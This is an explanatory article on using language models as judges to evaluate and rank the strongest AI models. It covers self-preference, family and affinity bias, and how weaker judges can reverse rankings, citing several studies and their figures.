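# Judging and ranking the strongest AI models when no stronger model exists

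## Why the strongest model has no stronger judge

Evaluating a language model means running it on a set of tasks and giving each output a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to decide whether a new version improves on the last one, and researchers use them to compare models across companies. Other language models produce a growing share of these verdicts. The model that produces the verdicts is the judge model, and the model whose outputs it scores is the evaluated model. The usual advice is to use the most capable judge available.

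The advice to judge a model with a stronger one works for nearly every model, but it fails for the most capable one because no stronger model exists. Following it also requires already knowing which model is strongest.

### How an output gets a verdict

The simplest way to judge a model's work is an exact check, in which a program compares an answer with the one right answer or runs code against tests. Most of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way. A summary or a research plan can be good in many ways, so a person with the right knowledge or a judge model has to read it. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Evaluation best practices*, says that metrics may miss nuance, while human judgment gives the highest quality but is slow and expensive, and experts disagree.

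A true label is a verdict that everyone accepts as correct, whether it comes from an answer key, a check or an expert. A judge's agreement rate is the share of cases in which its verdict matches the true label.

A judge can score one output at a time, say from 0 to 10, or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), warns that the two methods often rank outputs differently. A judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to choose the first when it sees them side by side. It may also pick X over Y and Y over Z without picking X over Z.

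The other distinction that matters here is between a model's level and its rank. A level is a position on a fixed scale, such as "a specialist would accept this work with minor edits". A rank only places one model above or below another. Judge bias is the average score a judge gives a model minus the score true labels would give it, and the two measurements react to it differently:

reported gap between A and B = true gap + (judge bias for A − judge bias for B)

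Suppose model A deserves 8.0 and model B deserves 7.6. A judge that takes two points off every model gives them 6.0 and 5.6, so both scores are wrong but the order is right. A judge that takes two points off A and only one off B gives them 6.0 and 6.6, so the order is wrong too. Bias that is equal across models doesn't change their ranking, but unequal bias can reverse it, and the smaller the true gap between two models, the smaller the difference in bias needed to do so.

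Real judges behave much like this. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant, then had three judge models grade all 1,602 runs. The strictest judge marked 22.2% of runs fully successful and the most lenient 48.9%, but the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, except in the top two places. *Judging the Judges* (2024) had suggested that cheaper judging methods may be enough if the aim is only to find out which model is better, not to estimate actual scores.

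Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on the same cancellation to compare a model with a later, modified version of itself. He argues that the judge can be less capable than the model it evaluates, because blind spots that stay the same before and after the change cancel out, unless the change falls entirely inside them. This is a fair argument for comparing two versions of one model, but two rival models from different companies write and fail differently, so a judge's bias may not be equal for both.

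### Why developers adopted judge models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), the founding study of model judges, compared their preferences with those of 58 experts and of thousands of members of the public who had voted on chatbot answers. Strong judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the human experts agreed with one another. If a model agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would, there is little reason to pay the second expert.

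Cost did the rest. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, points out that human grading can't keep pace when evaluation must run continuously during training or across a large public leaderboard. K-Bench gives a sense of the prices: 4,806 assessments, in each of which the judge opened about four files on average, cost $996.99, or roughly 21 cents apiece. (Judges aren't always the cheap part. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for choosing models for particular applications, the judge calls cost more than twice as much as the work under judgment.)

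Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, think the field adopted model judges too quickly. They find that the practice assumes models can stand in for human judges, are capable evaluators, can scale, and are cheap. Researchers validate judge models by correlation with human verdicts. The paper's sharpest objection is that studies collect those verdicts under different definitions and scales, so a high correlation can be weaker evidence than it appears.

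The founding result readily suggests the strongest-judge rule, which is to use the most capable available model as judge. OpenAI's guide tells developers, "Use the most capable model to grade if you can". hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), a practitioners' FAQ, also recommends starting with the most capable models to establish good agreement with human labels, and cutting costs later. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to check a customer-service bot, because the bot is usually a smaller model than the judge and a human can label a few hundred cases to confirm that the judge works.

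OpenAI's example of a most capable model is o3, which its later releases have long overtaken. The rule applies to whichever model ranks first, and that model changes every few months.

### Three premises and an empty set

Most people who choose a judge with care hold some version of three premises. Each is reasonable alone.

The **capability premise** is that a judge should be at least as capable as the model it judges. The main argument for it comes from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), who argue in *JudgeBench* that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly will also struggle to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They built their benchmark on this idea by taking hard questions with known answers, sampling several answers to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and keeping only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once. This left 350 pairs of answers,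 one correct and one subtly incorrect, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as errors. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

Judges have improved since then, but the choice of judge still matters. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast judges, which give a verdict without reasoning first, on the same benchmark. The best was 18 points more accurate than the worst.

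A judge may not need to be stronger than the model it judges, because checking can be easier than doing. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that most of the cheap judges it tried were not measurably worse than frontier models at deciding whether a proof passes, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. A weaker judge therefore seems good enough for pass/fail decisions. But separating two models that both pass nearly everything requires graded scores, and the frontier models were better at those. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

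People face the same limit. According to an article in ACM Queue, most of us can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in a doctoral-level solution.

One premise is that a model should not grade its own work. Models tend to overrate their own outputs, which is known as self-preference. Even an impartial model would be likely to miss the same mistakes when grading that it missed when writing. According to the practitioners' FAQ on hamel.dev, however, using the same model in both roles is usually fine, because the judge has a narrower task than the system it checks and what matters in the end is agreement with human labels. That holds for yes-or-no checks with a labelled test set, but people ranking the best models on their hardest work often have no such labels.

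The **family premise** is that a judge should not grade its own family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends a judge from a different family for any comparison between vendors. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), on steering models with written specifications, explains that a judge tends to over-credit answers in its own family's style. The family premise includes the self-grading premise, since every model belongs to its own family, but it is useful to separate them because many evaluators accept the self-grading premise while ignoring the rest of the family premise.

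As an example, we use five models from three developers: A1 and A2 from developer A, B1 and B2 from developer B, and C1 from developer C. We assume for now that everyone knows the true order of strength, which is A1, B1, A2, C1, B2. The table applies the premises in order, and each column keeps the exclusions from the columns to its left.

| Evaluated model | Judges at least as capable | After removing the model itself | After removing its family |
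|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1 | none | none |
| B1 | A1, B1 | A1 | A1 |
| A2 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1 | B1 |
| C1 | A1, B1, A2, C1 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1, A2 |
| B2 | A1, B1, A2, C1, B2 | A1, B1, A2, C1 | A1, A2, C1 |

The capability and self-grading premises are enough to leave A1 with no eligible judge. The family premise only limits the alternatives. If an evaluator drops the capability premise and lets a weaker model judge A1, the family premise still rules out A2, which is easy to obtain but comes from the same company.

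A model below first place can also lack a judge. If developer A improves A2 until it overtakes B1, the only model above A2 is its sibling A1, so A2 loses its judge. Pairwise comparisons are harder to judge than single scores because the judge has to be eligible for both models. Of the ten possible pairs in the table, only four have an eligible judge: B1 against C1, B1 against B2, A2 against C1, and C1 against B2. If A1 and B1 were tied for first, each could grade the other, but no model on the list could compare the two.

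### The circularity

The toy example assumed a known order of strength. In practice, the evaluation is supposed to find that order, so evaluators need a judge before they have the ranking that would tell them which judge is strongest.

The judge's scores can then appear to confirm a wrong first guess. Suppose a researcher believes that B1 is the strongest model and makes it the judge. A1 is better by 0.3 points, but B1 adds 0.5 points to the scores of its own outputs and none to anyone else's. B1 finishes first by 0.2 points, and the researcher concludes that it was the right choice of judge.

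Something close to this happened in K-Bench, where OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was both a contestant and one of the three judges. It came first on the pooled scores with 8.04 out of 10, 0.42 ahead of Anthropic's claude-opus-5, but each of the other two judges ranked claude-opus-5 first. An evaluator who applied the strongest-judge rule to the pooled table would have made gpt-5.6-sol the sole judge, and it would have ranked itself first. Brueckner and colleagues report the top of their table as unresolved, which seems right.

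A ranking from an earlier date can sometimes break this circle. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) deals with tests on which several models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. It typically takes the three strongest models of the previous half-year as candidate judges and selects the one with the lowest prediction error on the other models of that period. Across 16 newer models, the results did not depend strongly on which of the three was the judge, so an approximate ranking is enough to start from. However, the judge is half a year older than the models it judges, and may be weaker than they are if the field has advanced in the meantime.

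Another option is to rank candidate judges by their accuracy on cases with true labels rather than by general capability. *Towards Spec Learning* did this with 80 labelled pairs from three datasets. It chose GLM-5.1, which comes from a different family than the evaluated models, over a closed frontier model that did no better than chance on the 20 mathematical pairs. General strength doesn't guarantee good judging on every task, but the samples are tiny. GLM-5.1 recovered 12 of 20 labels (60%) on one dataset, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over all 80 pairs, the reported percentages work out to 52 correct verdicts for each candidate. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) sorts candidates both by how well they discriminate and by how far they favour themselves.

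Either route needs outside information, either an old ranking or a set of true labels. Both are scarcer for the strongest models, because the old ranking predates them and few people can write reliable labels at that level.

### How studies choose their judges now

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest eligibility rule for judges among recent studies. No judge could come from the same organisation as any evaluated model. The study measured how often 19 models refuse requests for help with protein design, using 141 prompts at three levels of biological risk. The models came from 13 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, so the rule excluded nearly every well-known candidate. The final panel consisted of NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B-Instruct, Cohere's Command R+ and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, all older and less prominent than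 the leading models they graded.

The rule was hard to follow. When the researchers added an NVIDIA model to the test, they had to drop the NVIDIA judge, and they graded the new model with Jamba and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Meta already had a model in the test. Even the original panel was less independent than it looked, because checking company names does not catch a shared base model. The supplement gives the NVIDIA judge's full name as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which suggests a Llama base, and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was among the evaluated models.

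Replacing judges was also risky. In a side experiment on prompt wording, two of the three judges were unavailable and substitutes were used. One of them, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of the answers "non-responsive", while the other two judges applied that label to 17.3% and 10.5%. The affected answers turned out to be long and technical. Weidener and colleagues had to change their definition of a refusal for that experiment.

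The modest panel probably did little harm to the main results, because the task was easy. A judge can recognize a refusal without expertise in protein design. The three judges agreed closely (a mean of 0.887 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a simple program that searched for refusal phrases matched the panel on 97.3% of a 150-prompt sample. The same judges would have been a poor choice for deciding which model designed the better protein. Using judges no stronger than the models they judge does little harm when the verdict is easy to reach, but verdicts on frontier models are often hard to reach.

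*Remembered as Brief* (2026), which tests whether stored user preferences make models leave out critical information, first compared candidate judges with GPT-6.1 Terra on 40 archived answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash each matched Terra on 91% of the verdicts about whether an item was present. This applies the strongest-judge rule indirectly, by using Terra to check the judges, but it measures agreement with another model when true labels would be better. Because Luna is from the same family as one of the tested models, an item counted as missing only if Qwen3.8 Flash also judged it missing.

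*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) kept an existing judge for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, after checking it against the researchers' own labels. The judge matched 102 of 105 labels on whether an answer gave a faithful description. It had marked every answer faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies the researchers had found. A judge can therefore reach 97% agreement without detecting any errors, and the risk of this grows as the evaluated models improve and their errors become rarer.

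Some studies use judges related to the models they evaluate. *Beyond Leaderboards* acknowledges that the judge in its chatbot test comes from the same family as one of the compared models, against the paper's own recommendation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which studies a dental-hygiene coach, deliberately puts related and unrelated judges on one panel to see whether they score differently. It counts judges as related through training data as well as through the model itself, which is stricter than grouping models by company.

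### What each remedy gives up

The premises can't all hold for the top model, so every method for evaluating it has to relax at least one of them or use no judge.

Some methods give up the capability premise and try to help the weaker judge compensate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, a smaller judge reads an argument between stronger models before it decides. Panels of human experts satisfy the self-grading and family premises because the experts aren't among the models being ranked, but they give up the capability premise wherever a model is more capable than the experts. Pairwise tournaments relax the capability premise by asking the judge only which of two outputs is better, which it may still be able to tell when it can't score them. Schemes in which models rank one another give up the capability premise whenever a weaker model votes on a stronger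 one, and also give up the family premise if models may vote on others in their family. Exact checks need none of the three premises because they don't use a judge, but they work only for tasks where someone can write a check.

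## What happens when the top model judges itself or its relatives

When no stronger judge exists, the simplest option is to let the strongest model grade everything, including its own work. The harm depends on how much the model favors its own work relative to the quality gap between the top models, and both are hard to measure. Using another model from the same developer as the judge helps less than it seems to, because judges tend to favor related models as well as themselves.

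### Why a high self-win rate proves little

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 70 times. It may be biased, or its answers may actually be better, as a strong model's often are. The questions may also be too hard for it to judge, in which case it is guessing and will pick its own answer about half the time.

True labels show how often the judge was right. If its answers were better in 60 of the 100 cases, the excess is 10 points. But the same excess can hide very different behaviour. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts:

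bias = (share of comparisons the judge should lose × how often it picks itself in them) − (share it should win × how often it picks the rival in them)

In 100 comparisons, a judge's own answer is better in 60 and worse in 40. If the judge picks its own answer in all 60 of its wins and 10 of its losses, it has a bias of 0.10, because it counts 70 wins instead of 60. A judge that picks its own answer in only 50 of its wins and 20 of its losses has the same bias. This second judge picks its own answer in half of the cases where that answer is worse, which looks like blatant favouritism, but random guessing would produce the same rate.

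### Pairs in which neither answer should win

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* avoids the need for true labels by testing judges only on answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown once in each order. The result counted as self-preference only if the model picked its own answer both times.

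Some models contradict themselves more than others when the order changes, so these raw rates aren't comparable. To correct for this, the researchers ran the same test on pairs of answers by other models, designating one answer in each pair as the target. They then subtracted the rate at which the judge picked the target from the rate at which it picked its own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, for a self-preference score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear preference.

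The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relation to its self-preference, and better judges were not much less biased. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the two differed widely in quality. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. A model can also score near zero because it judges poorly. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 because it almost never picked the same answer when the order was swapped, and it did no better than chance on pairs with a wide quality gap.

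The study's main weakness is its definition of equal quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 window. Human experts who grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from judges detecting real differences that the scorers missed. This problem gets worse as the judge gets stronger, and for the strongest model no better scorer exists to confirm that two answers are equal. The study excluded its two scorers from the test.

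### Somebody else's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues control for guessing instead. They take a question on which the judge gave a worse answer than a reference model, and measure how strongly the judge favours its own answer over the better one. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to the reference, and repeat the comparison. Any preference for the worse answer this time can't be self-preference, because neither answer is the judge's. They count only the difference between the two results as bias.

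On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this control cut the measured self-preference by 98.76% on average across 11 models. This average makes the judges look somewhat less biased than they were, because some of them favoured another model's wrong answer more than their own, which counts as a reduction of over 100% and offsets the models that stayed biased. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average reduction works out to about 93%, but 7 of the 11 models kept a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

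The MMLU results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family show what the control removes and what it leaves:

| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers available | Preference for own wrong answer | Remaining after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

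The uncontrolled figures are high at every size, but nearly all of the smallest model's apparent self-preference was poor judging. The bias that remains after accounting for poor judging grows steadily with size. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer wrong answers to test. On MATH500, the largest Qwen model had only 20. A model that is hardly ever wrong will produce too few for the method to work. All of these models are far behind the current frontier, so the trend may not continue.

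Together, the two studies suggest that most of a judge's raw self-win rate doesn't come from self-preference, but that some judges do have this bias and greater capability doesn't remove it. It is less clear whether capability makes the bias worse, since it seems to within Qwen2.5 but not across 20 models from many developers. No standard discount exists for a top model's verdict on itself, so an evaluator has to measure that model's bias on the kind of task being judged.

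### Fixing the answer and changing the judge

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this for medicine with recent models. They took two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had all eight answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The main measure compares two views of the same answer:

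answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. The quality of the answer drops out because everyone is ranking the same text. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did, and all eight were biased in their own favour. The ranks in this table follow from the published win rates and averages:

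| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

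GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked itself first in K-Bench, has the largest bias here too. It finishes fourth when all votes count, but falls to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, when each model's vote on itself is excluded. The top three stay in the same order because the gaps between them are larger.

Claude Opus 5's bias of +0.97 is hard to interpret. The other judges ranked its answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded +1. Those judges are also contestants, and whenever one of them wrongly ranks its own answer above Opus's, Opus drops one place in that ranking. If all seven did this on every question, Opus would average second place among them and show a bias of +1, even if it deserved first place every time and judged fairly. The measure is therefore least informative about the model that matters most here. Physicians' verdicts would help to show whether Opus overrates itself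 or the other judges underrate it, but the study's physician review is still incomplete.

A model can seem modest in the scores it gives its own answers and still rank them above most others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. Its scores for itself were low because it marks all models harshly.

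Ansari and colleagues also had the models conduct 200 simulated patient consultations and rank the resulting conversations. The bias was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen3.5 122B fell from first place to last as the conversations went from two turns to eight, but at every length it ranked its own work higher than the other models did.

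### Hidden names and rubrics

Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't seem to reduce the bias. The judges in the main medical result didn't know the models' names, and when Ansari and colleagues revealed them for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Judges apparently respond to something in the text itself, perhaps its style or its way of reasoning.

Using a rubric, or list of grading criteria, also made little difference to the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without one, the bias was 1.26 positions. The rankings with and without the rubric agreed on 91.5% of pairs and on the top answer 87.1% of the time, but they put all eight answers in the same order only 16.1% of the time. Most of the differences were between answers of similar quality, where a ranking of top models is most fragile.

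*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* had more success by making judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five choices deciding the verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict is less reliable. In the same study it sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues found the same for several Qwen models. Cutting the bias by about a third is useful, but a strongly biased judge would still be unfit to compare itself with a close rival.

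### How the bias reaches relatives

If judges respond to the text rather than the name on it, they should also favour models that write or reason as they do. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show separately how much a model favours its relative, such as Terra favouring Sol.

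*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from image captions. Twelve models that handle both images and text each captioned 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each captioner did, the researchers found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. Models in some families also favoured each other's captions, which the researchers tentatively attribute to reused components and overlapping training data.

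A judge can come to favour a relative in two ways, one of which is through training data. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, and the trained model picks up the other's habits. A judge related to the generating model may then reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues call this bias preference leakage (*Preference Leakage*, 2025). The judge may be the generating model itself, a model built from it, a model it was built from, or another member of its family.

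To isolate the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits picked up from other models. The three "teachers" then judged the students against each other. If a student wins 60% of its comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher judges, the average is 50%, and the win rate from its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The leakage score averages this excess across the two students.

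With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% for students based on Mistral-7B and 27.9% for students based on Qwen-2.5-14B. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so leakage isn't inevitable. Leakage was stronger when more of the training data came from the related model, and strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly superficial features that recur often, such as formatting.

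Leakage is a particular problem when the strongest model is the judge, because developers also like to use that model to generate training data. It may therefore judge many models that were trained on its outputs. These can come from other companies, and since most developers don't disclose their training data, an evaluator may not know which models are affected.

The other way doesn't require any shared history. A judge may favour a model because the two get the same things right and wrong, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call affinity bias. Measuring it requires a measure of similarity that isn't inflated by accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted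 probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as close. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement, positive when it is higher, and negative when it is lower.

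For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and are certain of every answer. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. An older measure, error consistency, would count two wrong answers as agreement even if they were different.

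Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar nine judges were to 39 evaluated models on 8,707 hard questions. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated accuracy and similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

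Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. It was weakest for the larger Qwen and Llama judges, so capability seems to reduce affinity bias without removing it.

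Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A frontier judge from another company is therefore less independent than it appears, and it may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. A judge equally similar to all the top models would overrate them equally, so the ranking need not change. But the ranking is distorted when some candidates are more similar to the judge than others, as models from its own family usually are.

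### When the judge comes first by a small margin

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that helps university students postpone exams and compared seven models for the job on 43 questions. GPT-5.4 was both one of the seven and the judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 on correctness and on whether the university's documents supported it. Its own answers ranked first, averaging 1.833 over three runs, while those of the runner-up, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 1.766.

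The lead of 0.067 amounts to about six points on the scoring scale per run. Farinas and colleagues estimate the noise on this benchmark at about 0.08, so the lead could be due to chance. Their estimate is rough because it comes from varying the settings of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

To test for self-preference, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, neither of which was a candidate, score all seven models again:

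| Judge | Score for GPT-5.4 | Best other model | Lead of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.833 | 1.766 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.967 | 1.932 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.857 | 1.824 (Opus 4.5) | 0.033 |

Both outside judges also ranked GPT-5.4 first and gave it a higher score than it gave itself. Its lead is only about half as large in their scores, which is consistent with mild self-preference, but the difference is well within the noise. Farinas and colleagues rightly conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

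GPT-5.4 would evidently have come first without its own vote. That doesn't show it is the best of the seven, because all three judges scored the same candidates on the same 43 questions. If those questions happened to suit GPT-5.4, adding more questions might correct for that, but adding judges wouldn't. The study's human raters scored only Llama 3.2 3B's answers, so their scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 is the best either.

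Outside judges can re-score a public benchmark more easily than a company's internal work, which is what Anthropic's R&D Automation Index evaluates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings.

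The index measures a level, not a rank, so the raters' bias doesn't cancel out. A constant error can't explain the rise, because the February figure was below 1% and so the error could have added at most one point. But the error may grow as Claude does more, because if the raters tend to say that Claude led a project when it only did much of the work, they will have more chances to make that mistake. To check this, Anthropic would have to let people or unrelated models rate a sample of the same projects.

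## What a weaker judge gets wrong about stronger models

An evaluator who doesn't trust the top model to grade itself can use a slightly weaker model from another developer. This removes most of the favouritism, but a judge that relies on its own answers will mark a stronger model wrong wherever the stronger model is right and the judge is wrong, so the best models can lose the most points. A small set of true labels can correct the scores. But when judging is about as hard as answering, using a weaker judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half, and usually by far less.

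### How a judge can reverse the order

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Three stronger models get the same 80 right and some of the other 20, for totals of 85, 90 and 95. The evaluator has no answer key, so they use the judge's answers instead.

Every model matches the judge on the 80 questions the judge got right, which earns it 80 points. The judge is wrong on the other 20, and because each question has only two possible answers, a model can match the judge there only by also being wrong. The weakest of the three models is wrong on 15 of them and scores 95, while the strongest is wrong on only five and scores 85.

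With more than two options, two wrong answers can differ. If the models never pick the same wrong answer as the judge, all three score 80. If each model picks the judge's wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the order reverses again, with smaller gaps.

| Questions the model gets right | Score on yes/no questions | Several options, no wrong answers in common | Several options, 60% of wrong answers in common |
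|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95 | 80 | 89 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 86 |
| 95 | 85 | 80 | 83 |

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves the general result for questions with two possible answers. If every evaluated model gets right everything the judge gets right, scoring the models against the judge's answers completely reverses their true order.

They also tried this on MMLU, where each question has four options. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to score the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking differed strongly from the true one, though it wasn't reversed.

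Real models rarely know everything a weaker judge knows, so the judge's ranking of them depends on which additional questions they get right. Suppose A gets everything right that B does, plus ten more yes/no questions. A gains a point on B for each of the ten that the judge also got right, and loses a point for each one the judge got wrong, because B's wrong answer matches the judge's. A finishes ahead only if the judge got more than half of the ten right. (If the questions have more than two possible answers and B's wrong answers match the judge's 60% of the time, the judge needs to get only about 38% right.) The questions that separate two top models tend to be hard, and a weaker judge is likely to miss many of them.

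### How often models share wrong answers

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It compared all pairs of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, using 14,042 four-option questions. The average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance.

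Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Models from the same company shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for the company, which agrees with the work on affinity bias. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the company. The rate of shared errors was 2.2 points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 5.5 points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer or architecture mattered more.

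Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each provider and used its answers to score all the others. Every judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. A judge ranked fourth would therefore tend to mark down all three models above it, which are the ones the evaluator most needs to put in the right order.

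### Why a high agreement rate isn't enough

Judge bias consists of the points a judge wrongly gives a model, minus the points it wrongly withholds:

judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Here b is the model's true score, p is the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the judge passes), and q is the true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers that it fails). In the yes/no example, the judge passes all 15 of the weakest model's wrong answers and fails five of its right ones, which gives a bias of +10 points. For the strongest model, it passes five wrong answers and fails 15 right ones, which gives a bias of −10 points. The judge's agreement rate is 80% for all three models, so you can't tell from it that the order is wrong.

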